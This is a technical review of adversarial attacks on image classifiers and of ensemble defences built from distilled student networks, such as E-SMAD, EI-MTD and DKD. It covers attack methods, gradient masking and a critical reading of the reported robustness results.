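# Ensembles of distilled small models as a defence for classifiers

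## Attacks on classifiers, distillation and ensembles

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, and a small, deliberate change to the picture, often too slight for a person to see, can make nearly any of them give a wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They have proposed many defences, but stronger attacks have broken most of them.

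Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, usually larger one, the teacher. An ensemble runs several networks, its members, on the same input and merges their answers. The proposed defence combines these two older techniques by replacing a single large classifier with several distilled students, in the hope that a change that fools one student will not fool the others. *E-SMAD* (Naseem, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent version. Researchers disagree about whether the defence works. Some report large gains, others hold that neither distillation nor averaging adds any robustness, and a third group finds that such ensembles resist attack only to the extent that their training included attacks. Judging between these views requires knowing how a classifier produces its answer, how an attacker changes it, and how a test can mislead.

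### Logits, softmax and temperature

For each class i a classifier computes a raw score, the logit zᵢ, and the class with the highest logit is its answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The number T is the temperature. In ordinary use it equals 1. Suppose that a photograph of a cat yields logits of 8, 4 and 0 for three classes:

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 20 |
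|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 98.2% | 40.2% |
| dog | 4 | 1.8% | 32.9% |
| truck | 0 | 0.03% | 26.9% |

Changing the temperature does not change the order of the classes, so the answer stays the same. At temperature 1, the probabilities of dog and truck are both so close to zero that a student trained on them would hardly learn the difference. At temperature 20, the difference is clear. Much of what a network has learned is in the relative probabilities of its wrong answers, which is why Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, raised the temperature when they trained students.

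### Adversarial examples and the budget

Write an image x as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and let y be its true class, which the classifier gets right. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example within the budget ε if it meets three conditions:

argmaxᵢ zᵢ(x′) ≠ y,  ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,  x′ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The classifier's answer is now wrong, the change is no larger than ε, and x′ is still a valid image. In a targeted attack, the attacker aims for one particular wrong class.

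The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 (about 0.031) in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) takes as reference points. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and shifting each by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Conversely, an L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move one number halfway across its range, which exceeds the L∞ budget. A classifier that resists one kind of change may therefore be weak against the other.

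Neither norm matches human perception well, and real attackers don't have to respect either. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) still defend the convention in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A model that fails under these tight limits will almost certainly fail under realistic ones, although a model that passes may still fail under realistic ones too.

Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct classifications that the attack turns into errors. If clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) is 90% and the attack success rate is 40%, robust accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%.

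Either figure is nearly meaningless without a budget ε. At ε = 0, every attack has a success rate of zero. At ε = 0.5 in L∞, the attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guess. Between these values, a defender can obtain nearly any number by choosing ε. Even results at one stated budget are incomplete, because robust accuracy falls at different rates for different models as ε grows, so their ranking can change. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from its reference value in L2, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking. Naseem and colleagues set ε = 0.1 for three of their four attacks, roughly three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. This is a harder test for the defender, but it also means that their percentages are not comparable with those in most other work.

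### Five attacks

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss L, usually the cross-entropy −log p_y, which is large when the network gives the true class y a low probability p_y. Most attacks instead hold the weights fixed and adjust the image x to raise the loss. The attacker can tell from the gradient ∇ₓL whether to increase or decrease each number in the image.

**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

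x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every input value up or down by the full budget, ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and explained why such a simple method works. Take a linear score w·x over n inputs, with weights of average size m. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. This change grows with n even though ε stays fixed, so thousands of imperceptible changes can add up to a large change in the score. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM at ε = 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

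**BIM**, the basic iterative method, repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and clips the image to within ε of the original after each step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested it on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes. At moderate values of ε, it caused more misclassifications than FGSM, and its finer changes left the content of the picture intact.

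**PGD**, projected gradient descent, runs the same loop but starts from a random point inside the budget instead of from the original image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so the starting point hardly mattered. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat BIM and PGD as nearly the same attack and advise against counting them as two independent tests.

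**The Carlini-Wagner attack** has no fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the smallest change that works. In the L2 version, with δ as the change and t as the wrong class the attacker wants, they minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , −κ )

The second term measures how far class t trails the leading class. For the cat photograph above, with dog as the target, it starts at 8 − 4 = 4 and reaches zero when the two logits are equal. With a positive κ, the dog logit must lead by a margin, which produces adversarial examples that fool other networks more easily. A search over the constant c sets the balance between making the attack succeed and keeping the change small. The attack works directly on the logits and bypasses softmax. Because it can make the change as large as necessary, its success rate against almost any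 classifier should be near 100%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the size of the change instead, which is more informative.

**AutoAttack**, introduced by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, runs four attacks with fixed settings so that defenders cannot weaken the test, by accident or otherwise, by tuning it themselves. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using the cross-entropy and the other a ratio of logit differences. The third, FAB, searches for a minimal change, and the fourth, Square, is a random search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In tests on more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had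 reported for all but two, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for new defences.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights and defence, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs, and sometimes cannot do even that. A black-box attacker can still attack the model because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network often fools another with a different architecture or different training data. The attacker trains a substitute model, makes images that fool it, and uses them against the target. Transfer is central to the security of an ensemble because an image that transfers among the members fools them all.

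An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the particular defence. This is a stricter condition than white-box access, because an attacker who has all the weights may still run a standard attack that the defence happens to stop. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. Their reasoning comes from cryptography, where a system must stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. Many real attackers arguably have neither the weights nor the patience to adapt, and a defender concerned only with them may state that as the threat model, but the claim of robustness then applies only to those attackers.

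### Gradient masking

A defence can stop gradient attacks without removing a single adversarial example. It need only spoil the gradient, an effect called gradient masking. The cat photograph shows how little this takes. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

With logits of 8, 4 and 0, the factor 1 − p_y is about 0.018, which is small but usable. Multiplying every logit by 20, to 160, 80 and 0, doesn't change the classifier's answer on any image, so its adversarial examples stay the same. But 1 − p_y drops to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, and in computer arithmetic the gradient all but disappears. FGSM, BIM and PGD on the cross-entropy then have no usable gradient. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD failed until they divided the logits by a constant. Defensive distillation, which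 trains at high temperature to resist attack, enlarges the logits in the same way, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) observed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*.

Gradient masking was once widespread. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masking, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially.

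They also listed signs of it. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Single-step attacks do better than multi-step ones. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Raising the budget does not raise the success rate, or the success rate stays below 100% with an unlimited budget, although an attacker with no limit could substitute a picture of something else. Another sign follows from the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. If PGD does far more damage than BIM at the same budget, step size and number of steps, the random start has changed the result greatly, and the gradient at the original image was probably a poor guide. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) gives the general rule that switching to a stronger attack should not cause a large drop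 in accuracy when a model is truly robust.

The five listed signs are good evidence of masking. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), who studied defences that inject random noise, warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of these signs and still owe its apparent strength to masking.

### The distillation loss

A student learns from two sources at once, the true labels and the teacher's probabilities. With z for the student's logits and v for the teacher's, its loss is

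L = α · CE(y, softmax(z)) + (1 − α) · T² · KL( softmax(v/T) ‖ softmax(z/T) )

CE is the cross-entropy on the true label. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Hinton and colleagues used a cross-entropy in place of the KL term, which gives the same gradients, and got their best results when they weighted the labels much less than the teacher. The factor T² compensates for the teacher term's gradients shrinking roughly as 1/T². Naseem and colleagues write their loss without this factor and give each class its own temperature. At temperatures near 20, omitting the factor makes the teacher's influence about 400 times weaker. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

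Distillation can make a small network nearly as accurate as a large one. On MNIST, a large network made 67 test errors, while a smaller one trained on labels alone made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs at temperature 20. Hinton and colleagues also tried withholding every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The student evidently learns how the teacher generalises, even to kinds of input it has never seen. These results don't show whether it also inherits the teacher's blind spots. The loss does nothing to prevent this, because it compares student and teacher only on ordinary training images, not on altered ones.

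### Three ways to merge the answers

An ensemble can average its members' logits and apply softmax once, average their probabilities, or let each member cast one vote. These rules can give different results. Suppose three members classify an input as cat or dog. One favours cat by 10 logits, and the other two favour dog by 3 each. The average logit margin for cat is (10 − 3 − 3)/3 = 1.33, so averaging logits gives cat, with a probability of 79%. The members' probabilities for cat are 99.995%, 4.7% and 4.7%, which average to 36%, so averaging probabilities gives dog, as does voting, by two to one.

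Naseem and colleagues average logits to preserve how strongly each student favours each class. But a logit has no upper limit, so an attacker who drives one member to an extreme score can outweigh the rest, as the example shows. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) averages probabilities. A member's probability cannot exceed 1, so each member in the example contributes at most a third of the total. Voting limits each member's influence most strictly, but the outcome of a vote jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. A standard gradient attack on the vote would fail for that reason alone, which is another case of gradient masking. An attacker can get round this by using the gradient of the averaged logits instead.

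### Adversarial training

The defence with the best record changes the training itself. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's task of finding the change δ that increases the loss most for the current weights θ. The outer minimum is the defender's task of choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum afresh for every batch of images, and the network trains on the perturbed images. Grefenstette and colleagues used seven attack steps per batch, which takes about eight gradient computations where ordinary training needs one. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, by roughly ten points in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Adversarial distillation is a variant in which a robust teacher's probabilities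 replace or supplement the labels.

In the review by Athalye and colleagues, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031. None of the masking defences they tested on the same data at the same ε kept more than 9% on its own.

Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images, because it must draw a more complicated boundary between classes. This is a problem for a defence made of small models, unless several of them can jointly supply the capacity that each lacks. Grefenstette and colleagues asked nearly the same question when they compared one larger network with two smaller ones at an equal number of parameters, but their networks learned from labels and not from a teacher. For distilled students the question has three parts. Does an ensemble of several small students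 resist attack better at a stated budget than the one large classifier it replaces? How much training, memory and computation does it require? And does any gain hold against an attacker who knows how the ensemble works?

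## The case for a group of distilled small models

The argument for the defence starts with the training targets. A network trained on bare labels can keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain, so its output may change steeply near the boundary between two classes, where a small change to an image can change the predicted class. A student trained on softened probabilities instead learns to reproduce the teacher's more moderate estimates, for example that a particular cat looks somewhat like a dog and hardly at all like a truck. Naseem and colleagues hold that these targets act as a regulariser and smooth the student's decision boundaries, so that small changes to an image change the prediction less often.

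An attacker can still fool one smoothed student, which is why the defence uses several. If three classifiers each fail on 20% of the attacked images, and fail independently, a majority vote fails on only 10.4%. If each fails on 10%, the vote fails on 2.8%. But voting makes the result worse when the members are wrong more often than right. If each fails on 88% of the images, the vote fails on 96%, though the effect is weaker with more than two classes, since members may make different errors. Independence is also hard to achieve, because a white-box attacker can target all three members at once. Proponents therefore put most of their effort into making the students differ, by varying their temperatures, architectures or learned features.

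Most ensembles designed for robustness train all their members together, because the loss term that keeps the members different from one another depends on all of them. Students of a fixed teacher need only the teacher's outputs, so a defender with one graphics card can train them one after another, and can later add or replace a student without retraining the others. At test time the students can run in parallel, so the delay is that of the slowest student, although the total computation still grows with the number of students. Small enough students can also run on devices that could not hold the teacher.

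*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that such a group need not lose accuracy on ordinary inputs. The researchers replaced a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network, with three separately trained students of different architectures and averaged the students' probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the group's accuracy was 95.46%, against 94.91% for the ResNet-34. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, it was 78.15% against 76.71%.

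Cheng and colleagues wanted to prevent model extraction, in which a customer of an online classifier collects its answers and trains a copy on them. They trained each student with a loss that rewards disagreement with a simulated copy. When the attacker could see full probabilities, the group of students cut the accuracy of a stolen CIFAR-10 copy from 87.4% to 40.7%. When the attacker saw only the chosen class, accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 71.0%. A less accurate copy should also be less useful for crafting transfer attacks, but this is a conjecture because they did not test adversarial examples.

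### E-SMAD step by step

E-SMAD applies the argument to adversarial examples. Naseem and colleagues first train the teacher, a residual network with six blocks, on unaltered images, dividing the logits by 20 before softmax. They then fix the teacher's weights and train three students, one at a time.

Each student has its own list of temperatures, one for each class. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and the range 20 to 29, the list presumably holds the ten whole numbers in that range. The true class of an image always gets the lowest, 20, which keeps the target sharpest where the answer is known. The other nine go to the wrong classes in an order drawn at random for each student. One student may therefore divide the teacher's dog logit by 21 and its truck logit by 29, while another does the reverse. With v for the teacher's logits, z for the student's and τⱼ for the temperature of class j,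 the target q and the student's softened output p are

qⱼ = exp(vⱼ / τⱼ) / Σₖ exp(vₖ / τₖ),  pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / τⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / τₖ)

and the student minimises

L = α · CE(y, softmax(z)) + (1 − α) · KL(q ‖ p)

This is the usual distillation loss without the factor T². Naseem and colleagues do not give the value of α, so it is unclear how much the students learn from the teacher and how much from the labels. At test time, all three students process the image at temperature 1, and the ensemble predicts the class with the highest average logit.

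The random order is supposed to make the students diverse. Each student learns a somewhat different relation between the wrong classes, so their boundaries should complement each other. For the cat photograph from the previous section, though, the difference is small. A teacher that trains at temperature 20 must produce logits about twenty times as large as usual to fit the labels equally well, say 160, 80 and 0 for cat, dog and truck instead of 8, 4 and 0. A student that divides the dog logit by 21 and the truck logit by 29 gets a target of 98.5% cat and 1.5% dog. Swapping those two temperatures gives 99.4% cat and 0.5% dog, a shift of about one percentage point. The shift would be larger on images that are ambiguous to the teacher, but on a clear image the two students learn nearly the same thing.

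### Where E-SMAD's gain comes from

On CIFAR-10, with temperatures from 20 to 29, the ensemble had a clean accuracy of 91.83%, compared with 90.29% for the teacher. FGSM succeeded on 34.9% of the images that the ensemble had classified correctly, BIM on 40.5%, PGD on 88.7% and the Carlini-Wagner attack on 100%. Against the teacher, FGSM succeeded on 90.8% and the other three on 99.5%. The defence more than halved the success rates of two of the four attacks, FGSM and BIM. It also raised clean accuracy, which adversarial training usually lowers.

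These students, however, are as large as the teacher because they share its architecture, so the ensemble does three times the teacher's computation on every image. The experiment can show whether several distilled students resist attack better than one network, but not whether small models can replace a large one. Naseem and colleagues leave other ensemble sizes and mixed architectures to future work.

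They also report the average result for the three students attacked individually, which lets readers separate the effect of distillation from that of averaging. Their CIFAR-10 results for all three temperature ranges are as follows.

| Temperatures | Model | Clean accuracy | FGSM success | BIM success | PGD success | Carlini-Wagner success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Teacher | 90.3% | 90.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
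| 2–11 | Average student | 89.5% | 87.3% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100% |
| 2–11 | Ensemble | 91.5% | 87.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10–19 | Average student | 89.1% | 64.7% | 69.1% | 94.6% | 100% |
| 10–19 | Ensemble | 91.0% | 63.3% | 69.9% | 94.9% | 100% |
| 20–29 | Average student | 90.7% | 36.4% | 41.8% | 87.8% | 100% |
| 20–29 | Ensemble | 91.8% | 34.9% | 40.5% | 88.7% | 100% |

Raising the temperature cuts the success rate of FGSM against a single student from 87.3% to 36.4%. Averaging three students at the highest temperatures cuts it by only another 1.5 points, and against PGD the ensemble does slightly worse than its average member. Nearly all of the robustness therefore comes from temperature, but averaging reliably raises clean accuracy by one to two points in each temperature range.

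Averaging helps on MNIST. With temperatures from 2 to 11, PGD succeeded against the average student on 27.1% of the digits and against the ensemble on 16.0%. This is consistent with how majorities work, since the students were right on most of the attacked digits and could correct some of one another's errors. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, each student was wrong on nearly nine images in ten, so there were few correct predictions to combine.

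The gap between BIM and PGD is the most troubling feature of the table. Both attacks took ten steps of size 0.01 within the same budget, so they differ only in PGD's random start. They did equally well against the teacher, but against the ensemble the gap was 0.3 points at the lowest temperatures, 25 in the middle range and 48 at the highest. Such a gap is a sign of gradient masking, and here it grows with the apparent robustness.

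The loss suggests how this could happen. Take a student whose logits for the cat are 8, 4 and 0. At temperature 1 it gives cat 98.2%, so the label term is already small. At temperatures of 20 and above, the same logits give cat only about 40%, while the target is 98% or more. The distillation term therefore keeps increasing the student's logits until they approach the teacher's 160, 80 and 0. When the student then runs at temperature 1, the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero, as it was for the enlarged logits in the previous section. At temperatures from 2 to 11 the logits need to grow far less. At temperature 2, for example, a cat logit of 16 is enough for near certainty. If this explanation is right, protection against FGSM and BIM should rise with the temperature, and it does.

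This explanation does not easily account for the teacher's results. The teacher's logits should be just as large, but BIM and PGD each succeeded against it on 99.5% of the images. The attacks may have computed its gradient at its training temperature of 20, which would undo the masking, but Naseem and colleagues do not specify this. A simple test would be to divide the students' logits by 20 before computing the gradient, which would not change any predicted class. If BIM then succeeded on close to 100% of the images, masking would explain most of the gain. Croce and Hein exposed the weakness of another CIFAR-10 defence in a similar way. Naseem and colleagues ran only the four standard attacks, none of them adaptive.

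Some of the figures are weaker evidence against the defence than they appear. The budget of 0.1 is severe for CIFAR-10, and a defence that fails there may keep some robustness at 8/255. A clean accuracy of 91.83% and a PGD success rate of 88.7% give a robust accuracy of 10.4%, about the same as guessing among ten classes, but few defences would do well under such an attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a success rate of 100%, but Naseem and colleagues state no limit on how far it may change the image, so a rate near 100% was likely whatever the defence. They also do not report how large the changes were.

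The same attack succeeded on only 30.9% of MNIST digits against the ensemble and 30.5% against the undefended teacher. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should not fail on about 70% of digits. The most likely cause is that the search stopped too early, after at most 100 steps in each of nine rounds, so these MNIST figures are not evidence that either model is robust.

Naseem and colleagues compared E-SMAD with three earlier ensembles, ADP, GPMR and GAL, whose training includes a term that makes the members differ. E-SMAD did better on CIFAR-10, where BIM and PGD succeeded against the other three on every image. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it did worse than two of them under PGD, which succeeded against E-SMAD on 78.9% of the images, GAL on 72.9% and GPMR on 54.2%. E-SMAD may well be better than these three under the attacks chosen,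 but the comparison includes no adversarially trained network, so it does not show how E-SMAD compares with adversarial training, the defence with the best record.

### Small students on cheap devices

*EI-MTD* (Qian, Shao and colleagues, 2020) builds a group of small classifiers to run on cameras and similar devices at the edge of a network. These devices have little memory, so they need compressed models, which tend to be easier to attack. A data centre has enough computing power to train a large network adversarially, so the scheme does that training there and distils the result into the small models.

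The teacher is a ResNet-101 adversarially trained on ImageNet. Its six students are two versions each of MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and SqueezeNet, architectures designed for phones and other light hardware. In the experiment, each student ran on its own Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer with 1 GB of memory, and an ordinary PC distributed the requests among the Pis.

The students learn from the teacher's softened probabilities alone, without the true labels. Write Jₖ for the distillation loss of student k, and gₖ for the gradient of that loss with respect to the image, which is the direction a gradient attack on student k would follow. The K students together minimise

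L = (1/K) Σₖ T² Jₖ + λ · log Σₐ‹ᵦ exp( cos(gₐ, gᵦ) )

The second term, weighted by λ, penalises aligned gradients. The cosine is 1 when two students' gradients point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth approximation of the largest cosine among the 15 pairs, which would be hard to minimise directly by gradient descent. If no two students share an attack direction, an image that fools one should be less likely to fool the others. The drawback is that the six students can no longer be trained separately, because the penalty depends on all their gradients.

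In Qian and colleagues' system, the PC picks one student at random for each request and uses only that student's output, rather than averaging the outputs of all the students. Each image therefore needs only one pass through a small network. This is a moving target defence, meaning one that keeps changing the system the attacker faces. It is meant to hinder an attacker who queries the service repeatedly to find out which substitute model most resembles it.

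The probabilities come from solving a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The defender moves first and commits to a probability for each student. The other player is either a legitimate user, who sends an ordinary image, or an attacker, who may know these probabilities and picks the substitute model that will do the most damage. The defender's payoff is average accuracy, weighted by the expected share of each kind of request. If all requests are legitimate, the solution is to always use MobileNetV2-1.0, which has the highest clean accuracy (68.9%). If all requests are hostile, the six probabilities range from 9% for ShuffleNetV2-1.0 to 31% for SqueezeNet-1.1.

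The following table shows how accurate each student remained when PGD images came from five different substitutes.

| Student | MobileNetV2-1.0 as substitute | ShuffleNetV2-1.0 | SqueezeNet-1.0 | ResNet-18 | VGG-13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2-1.0 | 25.9% | 53.4% | 51.7% | 56.7% | 50.5% |
| MobileNetV2-0.75 | 30.1% | 50.7% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 49.9% |
| ShuffleNetV2-1.0 | 50.2% | 18.6% | 54.0% | 49.3% | 53.8% |
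| ShuffleNetV2-0.5 | 52.8% | 27.2% | 50.6% | 51.8% | 57.1% |
| SqueezeNet-1.0 | 40.5% | 42.2% | 28.8% | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| SqueezeNet-1.1 | 41.3% | 45.2% | 31.1% | 39.0% | 40.1% |

MobileNetV2-1.0 kept 25.9% accuracy when the substitute had the same architecture, and between 51% and 57% otherwise. An attacker who guesses the architecture therefore does far better, and choosing a model at random removes that advantage. But the two versions of each architecture are weak against the same substitute. MobileNetV2-0.75 fell to 30.1% on images made for MobileNetV2-1.0, hardly better than MobileNetV2-1.0 did. The group's diversity is therefore closer to that of three models than six, even though the training penalised aligned gradients.

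The table also allows an estimate of how much random choice helps. Weighting each student's accuracy by its probability in the all-hostile case gives an average of 40.6% when the attacker uses the best substitute, MobileNetV2-1.0. The best single student for the defender is SqueezeNet-1.1, whose accuracy never falls below 31.1%, so random choice gains nine or ten points in the worst case. It also lowers clean accuracy by about four points, because the weaker students answer most of the requests. Qian and colleagues reported a larger gain, about 15 points over any single student, and found an advantage under all four attacks they tried.

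The effect of the gradient penalty is harder to judge. Accuracy under PGD rose from 27.3% with λ at 0 to 55.7% with λ at 1, but Qian and colleagues describe the students at λ = 0 as identical and the scheduling as in effect switched off. Six networks of different architectures cannot be identical, so the comparison may have changed more than the penalty. Raising the distillation temperature to 20 at a fixed λ of 0.3 also increased accuracy to 47.9%. Grouping the models does not account for all of the resistance either. On adversarial images, the distilled students were about 33 percentage points more accurate than normally trained networks of the same kind, and they had learned from an adversarially trained teacher. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) gives a general account in which adversarial training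 is the source of the robustness and distillation transfers it to the student.

The scheme defends only against black-box attacks. The attacker in these experiments has no access to any student's weights and picks one substitute at a time from a list of five. This is a reasonable model of an attack on a remote service, but it is less reasonable for cameras sold to the public, since a buyer could take one apart and read out the network inside. Qian and colleagues did not test an attack in which one image is made against several substitutes at once, which an attacker could use to try to fool whichever student classifies it.

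### Specialists and students that must differ

E-SMAD gets its diversity from small variations in the targets, while EI-MTD uses a penalty. An earlier paper, *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), takes a more drastic approach and gives each small network a different task. It addresses transfer learning, in which a developer retrains the last layers of a public network for a new purpose. An attacker can download the same public network and craft an image whose internal features match those of another class, and the image will often fool the developer's private model as well.

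Their defence adds a collection of what they call distilled differentiators, networks that each distinguish only two classes. The developer makes each one by pruning the public network, removing the filters and connections that the two classes hardly activate, and then retraining what is left. Because every pair of classes activates different parts, the pruned networks differ from the original and from one another. This use of "distilled" differs from the rest of the literature, where a student network is trained to match a teacher's probabilities.

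A problem with K classes has K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 3,403 for the 83 faces in one of the two tasks. Running a differentiator for every pair on every image would be impractical, so inference has two phases. The ordinary retrained model first predicts a class. The system then picks five differentiators at random from the K − 1 that involve that class. It accepts the prediction only if all five agree, and otherwise rejects the image as an attack. An adversarial image therefore has to fool the retrained model and five differentiators, and the attacker doesn't know which five.

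On the face task, the success rate of attacks aiming at any wrong class fell from 99.8% to 8.5%. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 98.1% to 91.6%, because one mistaken specialist is enough to reject a clean image. The differentiators share most of their weights with the public network, so the whole system needed only 3% more memory, but inference on one processor core took 2.11 seconds instead of 0.54. A rejection is also less useful than a correct answer. It is acceptable for a face scanner at a door, where someone can try again, but hardly for a car that has to read a road sign.

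Wu and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the defence. The attack's success rate rose from 8.5% to 80.1% when the attacker could reproduce the pruned networks exactly, and to 40.0% when the attacker knew the method but not how much of each layer the developer had pruned. They still conclude that the system is robust. The test appears to have used a single differentiator, and five chosen at random should be harder to fool. But the 80.1% success rate means that pruning does little to protect an individual differentiator once its weights are known. The rest of the protection must come from the random selection, and they don't report a success rate for an informed attack on the complete system.

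The pruned specialists differ because they have different tasks. Mirzaeian, Kosecka and colleagues (2020), in *Diverse Knowledge Distillation (DKD)*, wanted members that do the same task and still differ, and they nearly turned distillation around to get them. They argue that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on the same data learn similar features, and that a student copying its teacher will copy the weaknesses along with the skill. Their students therefore learn the correct answers from the labels, while the loss pushes their internal features away from the teacher's. With F for a model's features at a chosen layer, the new member i minimises

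L = (1 − ζ) · CE + (ζ/i) · Σ cos(Fᵢ, F_earlier)

where the sum runs over the main model and all the members trained before. A larger ζ puts more weight on being different and less on being right. The members join one at a time, each keeping its distance from a growing crowd, and then vote. If no class has a majority, the vote also takes account of each member's next choices.

Mirzaeian and colleagues measured how much the features of ensemble members differed. Three networks trained by ordinary distillation were more alike than three that started from different random weights, and networks trained with the team's own method, which is meant to produce diversity, differed most. The measurement covers features, not errors, and the effects on robustness were less clear-cut. On MNIST, with attack images transferred from another network, the ordinary distilled group kept 78.3% accuracy under the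 Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 81.3% for the randomly started group and 85.9% for the group trained with the team's method. On CIFAR-10 under FGSM at ε = 0.08, all three groups were within about two points of each other, with the ordinary distilled group slightly ahead.

The white-box results are much weaker than they look, because the attacks on the ensemble did not target it as a whole. Under FGSM at ε = 0.08 on CIFAR-10, the diverse ensemble kept at least 71.9% accuracy, against 31.4% for an adversarially trained network. In one attack on the ensemble, the attacker makes a perturbation for a single member and applies it to the others. In the other, the attacker makes a separate perturbation for each member and adds them up. The second attack uses every member's weights and should be more dangerous, yet the ensemble kept 86.2% accuracy against it. Perturbations made separately can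 cancel when added, so this attack may lose much of its strength. Neither attack searches for a single perturbation that raises the members' combined loss, which is the obvious approach for an attacker who has all the weights.

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Several newer defences use a pool of students, but in most of them "student" does not imply distillation. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) protects a detector of falsified measurements in an electricity network. The defender copies a trained detector several times, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and retrains the copies on different data to restore their accuracy. Some copies also receive adversarial training, and the defender renews the whole pool from time to time. *MorphStrata* (2026) applies a similar idea to forecasting. It adds noise only to chosen parts of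 a Transformer, trains every copy on FGSM, BIM and PGD adversarial examples, and averages the predictions of a few copies chosen at random. It predicts a number rather than a class, so its results do not carry over directly to classifiers. Neither design trains students on a teacher's probabilities, and both use adversarial training, which E-SMAD does not.

The strongest recent result for a group of small models comes from Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*. They begin with one adversarially trained network and prune it in different ways. Four criteria for deciding which weights matter, each applied with three different portions of the training data, yield twelve small sub-models. From these they select a small team whose members fail on different inputs, using the score

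RD = 1 − p₂ / p₁

where p₁ is the probability that an attack defeats one randomly chosen member, and p₂ the probability that it defeats two. A score of 0 means that whenever one member fails, so does another. They set the threshold at 0.7, which allows a second member to fail in at most 30% of the cases where a first one does. The selected members then train together on adversarial examples. At test time the system consults them one by one and stops as soon as their average answer seems settled.

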